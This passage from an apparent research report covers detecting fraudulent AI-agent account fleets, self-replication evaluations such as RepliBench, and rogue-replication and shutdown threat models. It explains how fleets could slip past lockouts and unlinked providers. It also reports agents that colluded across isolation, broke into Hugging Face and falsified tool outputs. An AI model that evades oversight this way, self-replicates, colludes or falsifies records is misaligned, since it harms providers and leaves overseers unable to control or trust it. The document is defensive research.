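In this example, most matches are honest once more than about 0.5% of honest customers use the agent. At 10%, blocking every match turns away about 20 honest customers for each fraudulent sign-up it stops. At 50%, the fingerprint is equally common in both groups, so the website can't use a match to tell them apart.

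The result also depends on how common fraud is. Stripe's Emily Sands put multi-account abuse at about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies. At that rate, and with *h* at 10%, a match would be fraudulent 27% of the time, which might justify an extra check but not a block.

A second detail can make up for a common fingerprint. Suppose 10% of the fraudulent sign-ups with the fingerprint reuse a card from another account, but only 0.1% of the honest ones do. About 50 fraudulent sign-ups and ten honest ones then have both the fingerprint and a reused card, so the probability that such a sign-up is fraudulent is back to 83%. But the website now catches only about 50 of the 500 fraudulent sign-ups.

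It also gets harder to detect a fleet by counting sign-ups per fingerprint. If the website has 100,000 sign-ups a day and *h* is 0.1%, there will be about 99 honest matches on an average day, and a fleet of 100 would double that. If *h* is 10%, the average is 9,900, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 100, so the same fleet would not stand out.

### How many customers use agents now

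Network operators handle traffic for many websites, but their largest figures include every kind of bot. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a mid-2026 Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, states that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives Cloudflare's figure as 57.5% of webpage requests and notes that there is no standard way to count bots. Much of this traffic has nothing to do with customers. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare identifies, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for collecting AI training data.

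The figures for AI bots alone are much lower. In 2025, Cloudflare attributed 4.2% of requests for web pages to AI bots other than Google's main crawler. Akamai, another network operator, found that AI bots made up 1% to 1.5% of bot traffic on US commerce sites in late 2025. Both counts still include crawlers.

HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reported in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) that agents and browsers with built-in agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic across its customers' sites in December 2025. Multiplying that by Cloudflare's 4.2% suggests that agents made about 0.07% of page requests. The estimate is crude because the two firms cover different sites and Cloudflare may not recognize agents that run inside an ordinary browser. If sign-ups followed the same pattern, all agents together accounted for well below the 0.5% in the example.

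The use of agents is growing quickly, though. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that agent traffic rose 27% in August 2026. The firm identifies agents by their behavior, the names they give and, for some products, data from the agent's maker, so it probably misses some that hide.

Few agents buy anything. In August, 80% of agent activity was on product and search pages, and 2.1% was on checkout and payment pages, where a visit doesn't always end in a purchase. According to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026), 8% of consumers in a survey by the software company Salesforce said they had let AI buy something for them. The share of purchases made by AI is probably much lower, since the 8% includes anyone who has ever done so.

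Some larger figures from the 2026 shopping season include people who shop for themselves with help from AI. Salesforce forecast that AI would influence 21% of online sales in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday, but this includes purchases people make themselves after an AI recommendation. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% in a year. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe counted shoppers who clicked on links in AI tools and didn't give AI's share of visits or revenue.

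Companies that serve software developers may already have many customers who use agents. Osmonbekov reports that agents send 70% of the commands that retrieve data through Stripe's programming interface. One customer's agent can send thousands of commands, so the share of customers who use agents is unknown. But a cloud provider has similar customers, so it could pass 0.5% long before a clothing shop does.

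Three products accounted for more than 80% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security saw in August: Perplexity's Comet browser (40.7%), Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome (22%) and ChatGPT Agent (19.8%). Comet and the Claude extension run on the customer's own computer, and *FP-Agent* found that this computer largely determines their fingerprints. ChatGPT Agent runs in the cloud and its fingerprints varied much less in that study, so its honest users are the most likely to look like a fleet.

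ChatGPT Agent's share had been 6% in July, so its traffic roughly quadrupled in a month. HUMAN Security suggests users moved to the agent after OpenAI closed its Atlas browser on 9 August. A rule that flags any sudden rise in one fingerprint could have reacted to thousands of honest people changing products.

### Speed and timing

FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* argues that agents make velocity useless as a signal. A person can't make hundreds of transactions in a few seconds, but an authorized agent can. FICO, which sells fraud detection to banks, gives no data on how often honest agents do this.

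The argument works against rules that treat speed itself as suspicious, but many velocity checks count other things. An honest shopping agent has little reason to try 50 different cards or to have 200 payments declined, so counts of distinct cards and failed payments should remain useful. An honest customer also doesn't need 20 free trials, however fast the agent can open them. Counts per internet address will probably become less reliable than these, because a cloud agent may send many customers through the same addresses, just as an office does with its employees.

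Honest customers may also start to act at the same time. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) warn that agents with similar models and goals could time their payments alike. They are concerned about the strain on payment systems, but the same behavior could also trigger a fraud detector. If 5,000 people tell the same agent to buy a games console when the price falls below $400, all 5,000 orders may arrive within minutes. A system like SynchroTrap could wrongly flag them as a fleet. This is a prediction, and neither the note nor FICO measures how often it happens.

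### Checks designed for people

Davidovic and Tourpe point out that KYC and multifactor authentication (asking for more than one proof of identity) assume that a person explicitly approves each transaction. An agent might buy a book weeks after its user asked for it. The bank knows whose account it is, but it can't easily tell whether the customer wanted this purchase or the agent misunderstood.

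The point applies more to approving payments than to KYC, which a customer usually completes once, before an agent does anything. It is harder when an agent opens a new account, because the website may need to know which agent is signing up, who sent it, and what that person allowed it to do. The note suggests that regulators consider "Know Your Agent" rules, under which financial agents would have verifiable identities linked to legal entities.

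### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a website verify which agent sent a request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a working draft from September 2026, describe how it works:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the name of the website, the times at which the signature was created and will expire, and the address where the public key is published.
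3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can allow, limit or block requests linked to that address, much as it does now with internet addresses.

A program that only copies the agent's fingerprint can't produce a valid signature. In the example where 10% of honest sign-ups match, suppose that 400 of the 500 fraudulent matches come from imitators and 100 from people using the real agent. If all 9,900 honest matches have signatures, every unsigned match is fraudulent. Of the 10,000 signed matches, 100 are fraudulent, the same 1% rate as among all sign-ups.

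But signing is voluntary. If 10% of the honest matches were unsigned, there would be 990 of them alongside the 400 imitators, and only 29% of unsigned matches would be fraudulent. For traffic in general, Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, since most requests don't have one.

The draft states that a valid signature doesn't show who is using the agent or whether they are honest. The signature also doesn't stop a provider from abandoning one address and starting again at another, because the design is for honest agents that want websites to recognize them. A website should therefore give a new address little trust. Otherwise, a banned operator could return under a new name as easily as in a Sybil attack.

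The signature usually identifies a product, so a website can't use it alone to limit individual customers. If the website allowed five sign-ups a day per signed agent, the sixth honest person to sign up with ChatGPT Agent would have to wait until the next day. The provider knows which of its customers sent each request and could enforce a limit for each one. The website would then depend on how well the provider detects people with several accounts. Anthropic's reports of proxy services running 20,000 Claude accounts at once show that AI companies can also face customers with many accounts.

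### Registered agents and payment tokens

Card networks are building similar schemes for payments. Davidovic and Tourpe describe Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Suite as early experiments. The networks register agents and provide cryptographic signatures and tokens that stand in for card numbers. These measures should help merchants tell legitimate agents from malicious bots.

The note also describes mandates, which are signed records of what a customer allows an agent to do. A mandate under the Agent Payments Protocol, one of several new standards, can specify the agent, the kind of purchase, the spending limit and other conditions. The agent decides what to buy, but fixed rules check each payment against the mandate before it goes through. If a customer allows up to $100 of groceries a week, the agent's first $60 order passes, but a second $60 order in the same week fails.

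This is a velocity check keyed to the customer's permission instead of a device. It works the same way whether the customer has one copy of the agent or 50, as long as they all use the same mandate. But it mainly protects customers from their own agents and from thieves, because an operator who pays with their own card can sign a mandate with a high limit, or sign many mandates.

Payment tokens can also give a merchant information about the card when the device reveals little about the buyer. *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* (Krauss, 2026) describes Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, which let an agent start a payment with the buyer's saved payment method without seeing the card details. If the merchant also uses Radar, the token includes estimates of how likely it is that the card is stolen, that someone is testing it, that the bank will decline the payment, or that the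 buyer will file a fraudulent dispute.

Two customers with identical agents could get different treatment because their cards have different histories. Krauss doesn't report how accurate these estimates are for purchases by agents. They will probably be less accurate for a new card with no history, and they can't help with an account that requires no payment.

Incode's *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* objects that checking the agent and the mandate does not verify the person behind them. Incode sells identity checks, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the objection is reasonable for accounts that need only an email address. It is weaker when the money comes from a bank account whose owner has passed KYC. Even then, the verified owner may have sold the account or be a victim whose account the operator took over.

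### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to limit each person to one identity without revealing to every website who that person is. In one design, an issuer first checks that a person is real and has not enrolled before, using an identity document or a physical trait. The World project, for example, scans irises. The issuer then gives the person a digital credential. When the person signs up at a website, their phone combines the credential with the website's name to produce a code. The code is always the same for that person at that website but different at every other website. A cryptographic proof shows that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.

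If people could pass these codes to their agents, a website could tell apart the two cases that look alike in a fingerprint. A thousand customers using the same agent would present a thousand different codes, while an operator running a thousand copies with one credential would present the same code every time. If the website allowed five accounts per code, the operator would need credentials from 200 people to give each copy its own account.

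The scheme relies on a trusted authority of the kind Douceur described to issue credentials, and anyone the issuer enrolled twice could exceed the limit. People could also sell or lend their credentials, and some probably would, since there is already a trade in ready-made accounts. However, a credential that works only once per website is worth less to a buyer than a phone number that can receive a code for anyone.

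One privacy objection is that the issuer has to collect sensitive information to tell people apart, and people can't change their irises if a scan leaks, as they could a password. The separate codes stop websites from comparing their customers only if the designers get the cryptography right and people don't give an email address or card that links the accounts anyway. If many websites required a credential, people who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers, would have fewer websites they could use. Bans would also be harder to escape, which is the purpose for fraudsters, but an honest customer banned by mistake could not simply open another account.

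Simpler ways to identify the person behind an agent raise the same privacy concern. A provider could give each customer a separate signing key, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one individual exposes personal information and allows tracking. They recommend keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service. The Web Bot Auth draft covers neither authentication of human users nor anonymous authentication. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a deeper conflict between the internet's privacy norms and banks' duty to identify their customers.

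### Honest customers who fail the checks

A website could refuse every agent that isn't signed or registered, and every person without a credential. This would stop many fleets, but it would also exclude people whose agent comes from a small developer, who have no suitable phone or document, or who don't want to identify themselves for a minor purchase.

Some websites are already becoming stricter. HUMAN Security's customers blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August 2026, the highest rate the company had recorded, though it doesn't say how much of that traffic was abusive. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly imposed "soft blocks" on 7% to 15% of real traffic. He doesn't define the term, so the figure suggests only that mistakes are common.

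At the conference that Krauss describes, Roberta Del Monte Radford of Airbnb argued against putting every customer through extra authentication. She suggested building a profile of each user's behavior over time and saving the extra steps for the riskiest 1% of traffic. This suits a company with established customers, but a new customer has no history to examine.

A cloud provider could instead let any agent open an account with a small quota, and require a face match or personhood credential only from customers who ask for GPUs. Most honest customers would never face that check, while an operator who wanted GPUs on a hundred accounts would have to find people to pass it. Operators could still abuse the small quotas, so the provider would have to keep them low enough that even a thousand of them together were not worth much.

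## Do tests of AI self-replication include these checks?

An AI agent that could open accounts, get money and rent computing power without help might keep running after its developer tried to turn it off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for these abilities because copies of such an agent could do anything from sending spam to launching costly cyberattacks, and their spread might be especially hard to reverse. Sign-up and payment checks could still stop an agent that had escaped its developer, but the tests mostly measure whether a single agent can pass a check on a single applicant.

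### RepliBench

RepliBench, by researchers at AISI, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The researchers argue that a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own. They don't claim that a model that can do them all could replicate, because it might manage each step separately and still fail to do them in order.

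In one task, the agent must open an AWS account, which includes handling simulated email and text-message codes. In another, it must produce a selfie and a matching photo of an invented ID that would fool a simple KYC system. The researchers kept the agents in a closed environment and, where possible, used simulated payment firms and cloud providers.

In 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that five models could rent machines from cloud providers and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All five failed the KYC task, often because their ID cards were crude drawings. The researchers concluded that models would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human help.

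That conclusion may no longer hold. The researchers expected scores on the KYC task to improve substantially as models got better at generating images. Human help may also be easy to find, because people sell ready-made accounts.

### Later results

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report gives later scores for 11 of the 20 families. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These families cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, and installing and maintaining copies. AISI doesn't list obtaining money, so the rise may not include any progress at passing KYC checks.

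In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI warns that the tasks are simpler than their real-world equivalents and that a real agent would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected.

Other studies of replication leave out sign-up checks. *SOCK* (2025) grades how well models copy themselves and persist when working from a computer's command line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test of whether agents copy themselves without being told to, for example when heavy demand strains the service they manage. The agents work inside a cluster of machines like those companies use, so they don't have to open an account or pay for anything. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) also separates the ability to replicate from the risk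 of it, and measures how often and how severely more than 20 agents replicated out of control.

The most recent results come from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a test machine and installed a copy of an openly available model there in 81% of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33%. Of the older models, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs and GPT-5 in none.

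This is rapid progress, but it doesn't show that an agent could rent a machine under a false name. An agent that breaks into machines may not need to rent one. No sign-up check would apply in that case, and the machine's owner would have to notice the intruder.

### Ten tries at each task

RepliBench's main score is pass@10, which requires only one success in ten tries. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions.

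A model can reach that score while failing most of the time. If each try independently has a 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 52%. If a service locks out an applicant after three failures, the chance falls to 20%. The limit matters even more when an agent must complete several steps. The table assumes four, each with a 7% chance of success per try.

| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all four |
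|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 52% | 7% |
| 30 | 89% | 62% |

The last row shows what an operator with ten copies could achieve if the service allowed each copy three tries without linking them, and if one copy's success let the operator move on to the next step. If the service linked the copies and gave them three tries in total, the chance of passing one step would be 20% again. A lockout therefore does little against a fleet unless the service can also link accounts.

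An agent can also score above 50% by solving just over half of the tasks in a family every time and never solving the rest. A lockout doesn't affect such an agent. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by reporting how often single attempts succeed.

### What a simulated service leaves out

Evaluators normally start each attempt in a fresh environment so that earlier attempts can't affect the result. This makes sense for measuring ability, but a real company keeps records of failed attempts. It may apply stricter checks to an applicant who has already failed nine times, and if the tenth attempt succeeds, it still has those records as evidence.

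A simulated service with only one applicant also can't compare that applicant with others. AISI describes the codes that an agent must enter to open its simulated AWS account, but mentions no search for other applicants with the same device, card or behavior. If an invented ID passes a check that doesn't compare applicants, a thousand IDs of the same design could pass too, though a real identity-checking firm might notice that they all share a flaw.

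The simulation would also need data from other companies, like the records Stripe uses to recognize known abusers. A simulated payment firm without such records can check whether a card number is valid, but not whether the card has already been used to sign up for 30 free trials elsewhere.

These omissions make the tests too easy, but other features may make them too hard. Some models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished tasks they had not started. Real barriers can also be weak, as the mining group found at GitHub. RepliBench's scores therefore can't be converted into success rates at real companies, even for a single agent.

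### Rogue replication and shutdown

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has studied this danger since 2023. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR's first framework assessed whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems, but did not require them to steal their own weights. One task was to write a new agent that used OpenAI's models over the internet. OpenAI could stop such a copy by closing the account it used, whereas a copy with its own weights needs only a machine to run on.

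In 2024, METR published a more detailed threat model called rogue replication. In this scenario, AI copies outside anyone's control earn money, use it to get more computing power, and multiply. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. It thought the copies could probably get around basic identity checks, and that competent copies could hide most of their computing from the authorities.

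The assumption about identity checks is plausible for one purchase but less certain for a growing population, which has to make many purchases and may leave matching traces each time. But not every copy has to survive, because a group that stays hidden and can still earn money can replace the rest.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that shutdown would fail for a different reason. Once the copies are running in many places, nobody has the authority to stop them all. The organisation that first deployed the agent might also believe it had shut the agent down while copies kept acting in ways that others could trace back to the organisation.

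However, much of a shutdown can happen without a central authority, because each cloud provider can close the accounts it finds. The harder problem is that each provider sees only its own customers. Copies spread across ten providers that share no data would form unlinked groups, which lose far fewer accounts under the survival formula than one large fleet does. Copies that run on hijacked machines, or on hardware bought for them, have no cloud account to close.

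A government could coordinate the response, but there is little experience to draw on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to recommend what the United States should do, but a real shutdown would probably also need the cooperation of providers in other countries.

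### What 1,200 agents left behind

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had started the agents and paid for their computing, so the incident provides little evidence about sign-up checks. But investigators documented in unusual detail the traces that many parallel agents left, and how long people took to understand them.

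The agents left a lot of evidence. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. On the target's side, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI to analyze the log and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

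Some of this evidence was unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation*, reports that agents had falsified some tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases he saw were small, obvious tests, and he saw no successful changes to the original records behind the transcripts. Detection is therefore safer when it relies on records that agents can't access.

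OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on duty decided to let the test continue. Another team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, two weeks after the alert.

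Hugging Face discovered the break-in by combining several signals. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that an agent spent about two and a half days in the company's systems. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had linked thousands of actions to one attack but didn't know which model was responsible.

OpenAI found out by accident when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The delay at OpenAI therefore happened because people saw some of the traces but did not realize how serious they were, not because traces were lacking. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since set itself a limit of 30 minutes to alert staff after detecting a problem, and that the work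 pauses automatically if the problem remains unresolved.

### A test of detection across copies

A safe experiment could measure how much it helps to compare applicants with one another, which RepliBench leaves out. Researchers would build two simulated cloud providers on a closed network. The first would check each applicant alone. The second would run the same checks but also record failures, count attempts by card, phone number and device, and link accounts that share details or behave alike. If 100 copies of an agent kept 60 accounts at the first provider and five at the second, comparing applicants would account for the difference of 55.

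The researchers would mix fleets of one, ten, 100 and 1,000 copies with honest applicants, some of whom use the same agent. Different fleets would have different instructions, which would test whether the provider can recognize an operator as well as a product. Some runs would contain no fleet, and the people operating the detector would not know which ones. In each run, the researchers would record:

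- whether any copy got an account, and how many accounts were still open when the provider would grant GPUs;
- how long the provider took to flag the first copy, and how long it then took to close the others;
- how often finding one copy exposed another, which is the probability *l* that the survival formula had to assume;
- how many honest customers the provider flagged or turned away.

The second measurement matters because an alert at OpenAI did not lead to action. A response within 30 minutes might come too late to protect a free trial but soon enough to protect a GPU quota.

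Each fleet counts as one observation, however many copies it has, because its copies tend to get caught together. If the provider found 40 out of 50 fleets, the observed detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The researchers should also run some fleets whose copies can share what they learn and others whose copies can't. The July agents pooled their discoveries, and pass@10 doesn't measure how much pooling would help.

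Software could do most of the scoring. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that recreates past incidents in simulation and uses code to judge the harm by checking the environment's final state. No agent checks its own work, and people decide the cases that the agents can't resolve. Each recreation costs $3.28 with five models under test. A run with 1,000 copies would cost more, but the scoring could be as simple as counting the accounts that remain open.

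The names, cards and documents would be invented and useless outside the simulation, and the agents would have no internet access. An agent in one of AISI's own tests left material on GitHub. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is now restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring, and reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model's restraint. To avoid teaching evasion, the researchers should publish overall detection rates but not the provider's rules or thresholds, and should not train agents on the results.

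The honest applicants would be the hardest to simulate, because a language model playing them might make them too alike, as happened with Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram channels. A cloud provider could solve this by removing customers' identities from its own past sign-up records, adding simulated fleets to them, and running its detector on the mixture in private. Two providers could also run this test on the same fleets, first separately and then with shared records, to measure how many more copies they would catch by sharing.
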